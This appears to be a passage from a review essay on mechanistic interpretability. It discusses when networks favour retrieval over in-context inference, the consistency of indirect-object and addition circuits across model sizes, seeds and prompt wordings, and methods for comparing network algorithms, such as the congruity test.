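Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a theory of when a network will favour retrieval over inference. Retrieval fits the training data better, but a program that carries it out is longer because it has to store every training task. The theory assumes that training begins with a preference for simple solutions, and that evidence for the better-fitting solution builds up with diminishing returns. After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of retrieval are

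η = γ*N*^(1−α)Δ*L* − ln 2 · (*K*_R^β − *K*_I^β),

and the share of retrieval in the network's predictions is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)). Δ*L* is the amount by which retrieval's average loss on the training data is lower. *K*_R and *K*_I are the complexities of retrieval and inference, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the equation to a network's predictions.

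Early in training the complexity term dominates and η is negative, which favours inference. As *N* grows, the first term catches up and retrieval takes over. More training tasks make retrieval more complex and so delay the change. Setting η to zero gives the time at which the two are equal:

*N** = [(complexity term) ÷ (γΔ*L*)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before in-context learning faded.

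Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, on linear regression and on classification. They fitted the three constants on some combinations of training time and number of tasks, then predicted the results for the rest. Across 72 maps, the equation explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in regression, and its predictions matched the network's 92 per cent of the time in classification. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The time before fading grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

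These results are impressive for a theory with three constants, but each task involved only one kind of retrieval and one kind of inference. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the theory to extend to the four algorithms for Markov chains, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that the length of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard an algorithm is for a transformer to implement. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead measured complexity from the trained networks, and found a similar trade-off in regression.

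### A race between circuits

The equation gives the same answer for every seed, but networks near a boundary can differ from seed to seed. Gibson and colleagues trained networks with 64 different seeds on 94 chains, a number close to the threshold in their set-up. Some networks formed an induction circuit early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

They explain the split as a race between two circuits whose outputs the network mixes:

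prediction = θ · (pair inference) + (1 − θ) · (single-token retrieval).

Training increases θ whenever pair inference gives the correct next state a higher probability. Each circuit also receives gradients in proportion to its share of the mixture, so the circuit with the smaller share learns more slowly. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore come to dominate the mixture, even if the other would have reached a lower loss.

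Two experiments support this explanation. The threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the attention pattern that induction needs, and it rose tenfold when they sped up retrieval by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced the sequence. Slowing one circuit does not change how complex either algorithm is or how well it fits the data, so fit and complexity alone cannot determine the threshold. The constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' equation might account for this effect, since they depend partly on how the network learns.

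A second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on capacity. Below it, networks that have learned pair inference eventually move to pair retrieval, but the time this takes grows roughly as

1 ÷ (7,000 − number of chains)².

Above this limit, pair inference should last indefinitely because the network cannot store enough chains for retrieval to be worthwhile. The figure is extrapolated, and another method gave about 5,000. In the simplified network, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the summary lowered the limit tenfold, which suggests that decoding is the main bottleneck.

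### Strategies that share a layer

Competing algorithms can also help each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each input had two labelled images, then an unlabelled image from the same class as one of them. A network could copy the label of the matching image. It could also memorise the labels of all 12,800 classes, because each class kept the same label throughout training.

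The researchers swapped the two labels in the context to distinguish these strategies. A network that copies should give the swapped label, and one that relies on memory should give the original. The networks copied at first and later relied on memory, but their final strategy was a hybrid because it worked only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context.

Both strategies used the same second layer, which copies a label to the output. The strategy changed because the first layer's heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, those versions behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. Both strategies need the second layer, so the ablation test that separated the sorting networks would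 not distinguish them.

The shared layer helps explain why copying appears at all. When networks were trained on data where only copying worked, they made little progress for a long time, but they learned quickly if they started with the final second layer from an ordinary run. The slower memory strategy therefore seems to help copying emerge before replacing it. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying would last if it did the task as well as the memory strategy. They made the matching image in the context identical to the one the network had to label, and copying no longer faded. The same change also kept copying from fading in 12-layer transformers.

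### Fading without rival circuits

Turnbull and Simon question whether fading requires separate circuits. They studied the regression task with kernel machines, which cannot form circuits because they combine a fixed set of features. As the training data grew, the kernel machines still generalised to new tasks first and then specialised in the training tasks.

The explanation comes from writing the retrieval solution as a sum of polynomial terms. Kernel machines learn the simplest terms first. The first useful term predicts from the average training task. The next is roughly proportional to

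Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*_new),

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the inputs and outputs in the context and *x*_new is the input whose output the model has to predict. On average, each *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ points in the direction of the hidden list β, so the sum works for new tasks too. Later terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the predictions towards them. On this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the retrieval solution.

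The theory also suggests that the number of training tasks matters mainly because a larger set more closely resembles the bell-shaped distribution it came from. Turnbull and Simon tested this by training 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that had the same average and spread but differed in kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalised and then began to memorise. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30 per cent of its usual value delayed memorisation, and when the researchers removed it, the transformers generalised until the end of training.

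This result is strong because the time at which in-context learning fades changes while the number of tasks stays the same. It does not show that transformers lack separate circuits, and the theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. In the Markov task, pair inference and pair retrieval use the second attention layer differently, so it is harder to see one as an unfinished version of the other.

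## Circuits in pretrained language models across sizes, seeds and wordings

Most of the networks in the earlier sections learned one artificial task from data that contained nothing else. A language model trained on ordinary text learns thousands of skills at once. Researchers have studied two of these skills, naming the indirect object of a sentence and adding two numbers, in enough models to allow some comparison. With indirect objects, the same general steps recur in models of different sizes, although different attention heads carry them out. There is also evidence that a single model may handle different wordings of a task with partly different components.

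### Naming the indirect object

A language model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) summarises the circuit in three steps.

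1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that Tom's name has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to mark the repeated name as one to avoid.
3. Name-mover heads attend to names and raise the logits of the names they attend to. Because of the mark on Tom, they attend mostly to Anna.

The circuit also contains negative mover heads, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, so they lower the logit of the correct one too. Wang's team suggested that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when the model is wrong.

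Merullo and colleagues found all these components again in GPT-2 medium, which is nearly three times as large. The main difference was in the negative mover heads. GPT-2 medium has one important head of this kind, which attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and therefore lowers the logit of the wrong answer. This head helps the model and affected the result more than any other head did, whereas its counterparts in GPT-2 small perform the same operation but hurt performance on the task.

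The researchers then gave GPT-2 medium a task with no obvious connection to indirect objects. The prompt lists three objects with their colours, and the model has to name the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that were most important for the two tasks, 25 (78 per cent) were important for both. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads. They direct the mover heads towards the right word, whereas inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong one.

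Overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found heavy overlap between component-level circuits for unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues found better evidence by intervening on GPT-2 medium. The model always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do with indirect objects, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

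### The circuit during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the same circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and their developers published 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can check whether a circuit in the finished model was already there earlier in training.

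The researchers first analysed the finished 160-million-parameter model and found the three steps described above. They then measured how much each step mattered at other checkpoints and in larger models:

importance of a step = (effect of ablating the heads in that step) ÷ (effect of ablating all the heads that could influence the same target).

The effect is the change in the difference between the two names' logits. The second step, for example, was measured by comparing the inhibition heads' effect through the name movers with the effect of all earlier heads through them.

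Once the circuit had formed, these scores stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent and above 70 per cent for the last step. The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 started acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and the model's performance hardly changed. At this level of description, the algorithm stayed the same even though the heads implementing it changed.

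All but the smallest of these models used duplicate-token heads. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 on the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied. As in GPT-2 medium, the heads that lower a name's logit helped the model by lowering the wrong name's logit.

These results are good evidence that the three steps are common, but the scores would not reveal an unfamiliar algorithm. They measure the contribution of steps that researchers already knew about, and a model with a score of 50 per cent could also be using another route. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks and one model family, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

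### What changes with the seed

The original Pythia suite has only one training run for each size, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether another seed would have produced a different circuit. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints with the originals. They can use these runs to check whether a component appears in every run, and whether it forms at the same time and ends up in the same place.

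Overall performance was very consistent except in two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden spikes in their loss during training. Runs with similar overall scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice tests with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5.

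Circuit differences are harder to interpret in pretrained language models than in small networks that add perfectly. Two such small networks give the same answer to every sum, so they can differ only in how they compute it. But two Pythia models trained from different seeds may get the same score while answering many of the questions differently, so any difference between their circuits may arise because they compute different functions.

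Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used nine seeds of the smallest model to study words with several meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They recorded how much each attention head at "lamb" attended to the word before it, which determines the meaning. They also tested whether the model's representations of "lamb" in two sentences were further apart when people judged the meanings less related.

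The timing was similar in every seed, with the largest changes between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability. But performing the same function one layer later is a difference in implementation, and the study does not show that the sequence of computational steps changed.

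The strongest head may also be doing something simpler than disambiguation. When Rivière and Trott tested the main run of this model on sentences with extra words inserted, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb", and only a weaker head still attended to "friendly". The strongest head therefore seems to be mostly a previous-token head, though in the original sentences it attended more to disambiguating words than to preceding words in general. Trott found that previous-token heads also form in layer 3 or 4 in the seeds of this model, so the two studies may well have found the same heads.

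Ablating two heads in layer 3 of the main run affected how well the model separates meanings. One head mattered more early in training and the other later, much like the changes Tigges and colleagues saw. In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating the chosen heads had roughly one thirtieth of the effect. That model has 16 times as many heads, so others may have the same function. Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablations across seeds, so the finding about layers is based on attention patterns.

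The cause of the split between layers is also uncertain. Rivière and Trott write that the seeds were trained on the same tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the documents were also shuffled for each new run and packed into different training sequences. Either the initial weights or the arrangement of the data could have changed which layer the head formed in.

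### Circuits for different wordings

All these studies assume that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first showed that the usual method for finding circuits would not reveal whether a model handled different examples in different ways.

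The method estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer, averages the estimates over all the examples and keeps the highest-scoring connections. To test the resulting circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from an altered prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (*M*(circuit) − *M*(nothing)) ÷ (*M*(whole model) − *M*(nothing)),

where *M* is the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers, and "nothing" means that no component keeps its original activations. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The score can exceed 1, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than nothing.

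Rai and colleagues compared circuits for addition with circuits for entity binding, a task in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must name what is in one of them. They also found a circuit using an equal mixture of the two tasks. Each circuit contained the top 5 per cent of connections. The results for Llama were as follows.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
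|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Only 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's connections belong to both separate circuits, while 15 per cent come from the addition circuit alone and 55 per cent from the entity-binding circuit alone. High faithfulness therefore does not prove that a circuit contains a single mechanism. With a cruder way of scoring connections, the effect did not appear in two of nine pairs of tasks.

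The researchers then looked for mixtures within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of words. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two, and another replaces names with labels such as "Person X". For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 new ones and on other variants that differed from that one in only one respect.

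A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it scored below the circuit found on the target variant by more than a margin that allowed for chance. To set the margin, the researchers repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's score varied. The median margin was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
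| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs, or about a third. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93. The loss grew steadily as the boxes got further apart in the list.

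Rai and colleagues suggest that, in the 86 pairs that transferred only one way, one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. A third possibility is that some sets of prompts yield better circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52 on new passive sentences, while the circuit found on active sentences that name the subject first scored 0.85 on the same sentences. When a variant's own circuit does worse than one from another variant, the method has probably missed useful connections. The margin for chance does not account for this, because it measures variation in the test prompts and not in the search for the circuit.

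The overlap between circuits, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, supports a cautious reading. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was only slightly higher, at 0.58, for two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant.

The strongest evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs that failed in both directions, where the median overlap was 0.45. Replacing names with letters caused this kind of failure in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. These circuits still work partly on each other's prompts, so they probably share some steps.

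### Grouping examples before finding circuits

To deal with mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits. Their method records which connections matter for each example, compresses each record to 20 numbers and groups similar examples with a standard clustering algorithm. It then finds a separate circuit for each group. The method does not need labels showing which variant each example came from.

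When given a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. All the indirect-object examples, and between 87 and 99 per cent of the entity-binding examples, fell into groups made up mostly of one variant.

The circuits found from these groups were less clear-cut. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, while random groups separated the variants in two. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method did not consistently outperform random grouping. It seems able to detect large differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones.

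### Accounts of addition

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how language models add, and these at first appear to conflict. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum, much as the Clock adds angles.

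For 36 + 59, each unit on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so it gives the approximate size of the answer but separates 95 poorly from 94 and 96. The first circle makes up for this because it places neighbouring numbers 36° apart.

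Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied basic arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and traced the answers to neurons that each follow a simple rule. One neuron might fire when the answer is between 80 and 100, and another when it ends in 5. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest logit. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Rai and colleagues cite it as an example of a model using several mechanisms for one task.

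Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Feucht and colleagues (2026) instead report a single base-10 mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for a range of addition-like tasks.

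The first two accounts probably describe the same computation in different units. Both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they cannot differ merely because different models learned different algorithms. The helix describes the activations of a whole layer, while the heuristics describe single neurons. A neuron that receives the wave with period 10 and stays off below some threshold will fire only for a few last digits. A neuron that receives the steadily growing part will fire for numbers above a certain size. Both would look like heuristics to a researcher who studied them one at a time.

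The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide the work in a similar way, with one handling the size of the answer and the other its last digit. The helix is also compatible with base 10, because its periods 2 and 5 divide 10, and a number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit. The four accounts could describe parts of one mixture, although nobody has shown this in a single model.

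The two explanations still differ on whether the model has a general procedure for adding. If it combines angles, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers, whereas if it relies on a collection of rules, its accuracy on a given sum should depend on how many rules cover it. A helix for the sum does not settle the question, because it shows the result of the calculation and not the method. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms that end with the same circle for the sum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark do not know exactly how the models they studied produce the helix.

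Rai and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit a shared mechanism. They compared five pairs of prompt types, covering two numbers versus three, numerals versus a question in words, and three phrasings of that question. Two pairs counted as failing in one direction, but only because the margins for addition were very small. No circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the target's own circuit. The circuits worked on each other's prompts even though overlap was low, at 0.36 between those for two and three numbers and 0.35 between those for numerals and words. Low overlap is therefore not good evidence of separate mechanisms. These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, which is too coarse to distinguish a helix from a collection of heuristics.

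Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that parallel mechanisms of this sort are normal in language models. Several mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to an output, and different combinations may be enough to produce it. We can usually expect a person who explains something well to be good at related tasks. They think we can't safely expect the same of language models, because a different mechanism may be responsible for each performance. The failures between names and letters give this view some support, but the results for addition show that a change of wording doesn't always bring in a new mechanism.

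### What a claim about a circuit should cover

Researchers who study people test a sample and then generalise to a population. Trott argues that interpretability researchers have the same aim but have not worked out which models count as the population or what makes a sample representative. Laboratories release models for their own commercial or scientific reasons, so the available models are not a fair sample of those that could exist. He proposes that researchers specify the respects, such as function, position or timing, in which they expect a finding to hold in other models.

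Name-mover heads show why it helps to separate claims about a type of head from claims about particular heads. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover heads in every model whose circuit they analysed. The heads formed after about 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size, and they took information from inhibition heads. Claims about these properties therefore have some support across sizes, but a claim that a particular head is a name mover would have been false for most of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model's training.

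Trott regards a shared function as the only strictly necessary condition for calling two circuits the same, and treats similarity in the other respects as further evidence. Timing seems a promising place to look for regularities. In his study of previous-token heads, the heads' growth over training correlated on average at 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token.

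Trott argues that generalisation will still be necessary even if automated tools can soon find circuits in any new model, because researchers will need a theory to describe what those circuits have in common. The experiments on mixtures add a practical reason: an automated search returns one circuit for each set of examples, even when the examples depend on different mechanisms.

A more serious objection is that few model families offer many seeds. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues list other suites, including one with 25 seeds of BERT, an older kind of model that does not generate text, and one with ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. A third team trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model but did not release the checkpoints. Trott accepts that the shortage makes generalisation hard to study, but argues that the question is no less important.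 He adds that a study need not compare models in every respect at once, and that a study of position, for instance, does not need checkpoints from training.

That answer is reasonable for small models but incomplete for large ones. The research on addition mostly concerns models with 6 billion parameters or more, and the studies described here do not compare different seeds of any of these models. They can show that GPT-J and Llama represent numbers in similar ways, but not whether a second training run of Llama would have produced the same mechanism.

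Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that comparing finished models is not enough. They want interpretability researchers, who usually study what a model computes, to explain why training produced that computation. They measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, changing the outcome during training, and designing training that reliably produces a desired property.

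Some research on small networks has come close to this. Gatmiry and colleagues could make every sorting network use its second attention layer by slightly enlarging that layer's initial weights. For language models, Biderman and colleagues cite the work of Chen and colleagues (2024), who changed when a model developed an internal representation of syntax and found that its grammatical abilities depended on that representation. The studies of indirect objects followed training closely but did not intervene to redirect it.

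The position paper also answers critics who think that neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for a useful theory. It points to thermodynamics and genetics, which predict random processes well by treating them statistically. It argues that theories of AI will probably be approximate too, but that even partial ones can predict outcomes and guide interventions.

Biderman and colleagues conclude from the work of Tigges and colleagues that a claim about one numbered neuron is too specific, because a different neuron may do the same job in another model or at another checkpoint. They argue that a scientific theory has to describe mechanisms at a level where they stay the same. This is sensible advice for avoiding accidental details, but researchers who keep generalizing until one description fits all their models can miss real differences, as happened with the template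 that fits both the Clock and the Pizza. Biderman and colleagues also note that high-level mechanisms can vary between training runs, and that this variation can change how models behave on unusual inputs.

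## Comparing networks without first interpreting them

Researchers do not have time to reverse-engineer every network, but they could group networks that share an algorithm and then interpret one from each group. By removing a layer, Gatmiry and colleagues were able to group networks trained to sort, but this worked only because the two solutions depended on different layers. More general methods compare the activations or weights of whole networks. These methods are attractive partly because interpreting each network separately may not show whether they share an algorithm, since one network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests.

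### Many explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations from mechanistic interpretability are identifiable in the same sense. They chose networks small enough that they could list and test every possible explanation. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

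There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas up to three levels deep. An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to specify which formula the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

The researchers tried the two usual strategies for finding an explanation. One starts from the circuit:

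1. List the parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output.
2. Run each part on its own and keep those that compute XOR perfectly.
3. Label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fits its activations.

In the other strategy, researchers start from a formula and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they patch those neurons with activations from another input, make the same replacement in the formula, and check whether the network and the formula give the same output.

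Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the other strategy, they tried only two formulas. Both could be matched to the network in ways that passed every test, and they found 159 such matches in total.

One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is the number of its two inputs that are 1, so it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. A researcher who counts everything above 0.5 as "on" will label the neuron "or", while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will label it "and". Later neurons may rule out one of these labels, but both fit if the other neurons already contain enough information to determine the answer.

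Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula strategy. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

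These counts overstate how much the explanations differ about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when both assign the same formula to different neurons, which is a difference in implementation. Adding a neuron that makes no difference also turns one valid circuit into another. More seriously, both formulas they tried passed perfectly, so a researcher who had tried only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

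Preferring the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, because in these experiments simplicity could not single out one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that helps people predict and control a network may be good enough. That standard is reasonable for a single network but makes comparisons unreliable, because two researchers could study identical networks, choose different valid explanations and conclude that the networks use different algorithms.

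### The congruity test

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this problem by comparing sets of networks. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher can apply this principle without knowing what the interpretation is, but needs a way to produce more networks that share it.

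Sun and Toneva produce these networks by altering components that do not matter for the task. If an attention head has no effect on the answer, replacing its output gives a network with different activations but presumably the same algorithm. Their test, called congruity, compares networks 1 and 2 in rounds:

1. Make two variants of each network.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
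3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts the activations of each from those of the other.
4. Take a variant of network 1. Score 1 if it is at least as close to the other variant of network 1 as to a variant of network 2, and 0 otherwise.
5. Do the same starting from a variant of network 2.

If *s* is the total score after *n* rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

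If the networks share an algorithm, variants of the same network should be no closer to each other than to variants of the other network. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so *s* is about equal to *n* and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0. For example, if *s* is 150 after 100 rounds, or 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.5.

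### Networks with known algorithms

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers between 1 and 10 contains each number exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. The other two look for repeated numbers without sorting the list, an approach Sun and Toneva call counting.

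A five-number version shows the difference. Given 2, 4, 1, 4, 5, one of the sorting algorithms produces 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, calculates the gaps between neighbours (1, 2, 0 and 1), and rejects the list because the gaps are unequal. One of the counting algorithms replaces each number with the number of smaller entries in the list, giving 1, 2, 0, 2, 4, and rejects the list because 2 appears twice.

Sun and Toneva converted each algorithm into a transformer using RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. They then trained 100 variants of each, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate.

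Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. For networks with different algorithms, it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. By the formula, these scores mean that variants with the same algorithm were closer in about 79 per cent and 99.5 per cent of comparisons, respectively. The intermediate score makes sense because the sorting algorithms share their first step, so congruity may roughly indicate how much of a computation two networks have in common.

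However, the conditions were favourable because Sun and Toneva trained the variants to reproduce the original transformer's intermediate results. This ensured that networks with the same algorithm agreed on its steps, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

The procedure could fail on modular addition. Two Clock networks trained from different seeds usually use different frequencies, and no linear map can turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Altering a Clock network's unimportant components would leave its frequencies unchanged, so its variants would nearly always be closer to each other than to variants of a second Clock network. The two networks could then get a congruity near 0 even though they use the same algorithm. The principle covers every implementation of an algorithm, but the procedure samples only those close to the network it starts from.

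### The test on language models

Sun and Toneva also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using the indirect-object task from the previous section. They made ten variants of each model and compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families.

Sun and Toneva take the low score as evidence that GPT-2 and Pythia use different circuits, as earlier studies had reported. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could make activations more similar within a family. Separating these explanations would require models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families known to use the same algorithm. It is also unclear what score to expect. Merullo et al. and Tigges et al. found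 the same three general steps in both families, so congruity should be high at that level of description.

Sun and Toneva add to this doubt with another experiment, which compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all kinds of token, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Two quite different tasks in one model scored much higher than one task in two families. The set-ups were not identical, but the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on which model the activations come from.

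The experiment on indirect objects also relied on earlier interpretation. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva altered only heads outside the known circuit, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with the two names swapped. They argue that the test needs only a list of unimportant components, not a complete circuit, and that activation patching can supply this list with little compute.

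This would take much less work than a full explanation. But if two heads supply the same information, patching can make each look unimportant. Altering both could then produce variants that no longer share the original network's algorithm.

The choice of alterations also determines how abstractly the test compares algorithms, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. If a researcher altered only components that had no role, even small differences between networks would count. If the alterations could change how a step works but not its result, the comparison would be more abstract. The researcher therefore still has to decide which differences matter, even without describing the algorithm.

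### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva support the test with theorems that connect the distance between activations, *d*(activations), with the distance between interpretations, *d*(interpretations). They define the second as the furthest that any implementation of one interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified form, the results are

*d*(interpretations) ≥ (*d*(activations) − *e*) ÷ (*L* + 1),

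*d*(interpretations) ≤ *d*(activations) + *e* + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here *e* combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the error that remains when a linear map converts each layer's activations into the output or the output into the activations. *L* limits how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes, and ω measures how much information about the relevant components is missing from the activations. κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation.

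The lower bound means that very different activations imply different interpretations if *e* and *L* are small. The upper bound means that similar activations imply similar interpretations if the other terms are small. When an algorithm has many widely differing implementations, κ is large and we learn little from the upper bound, even though these are the cases in which a researcher would most want help.

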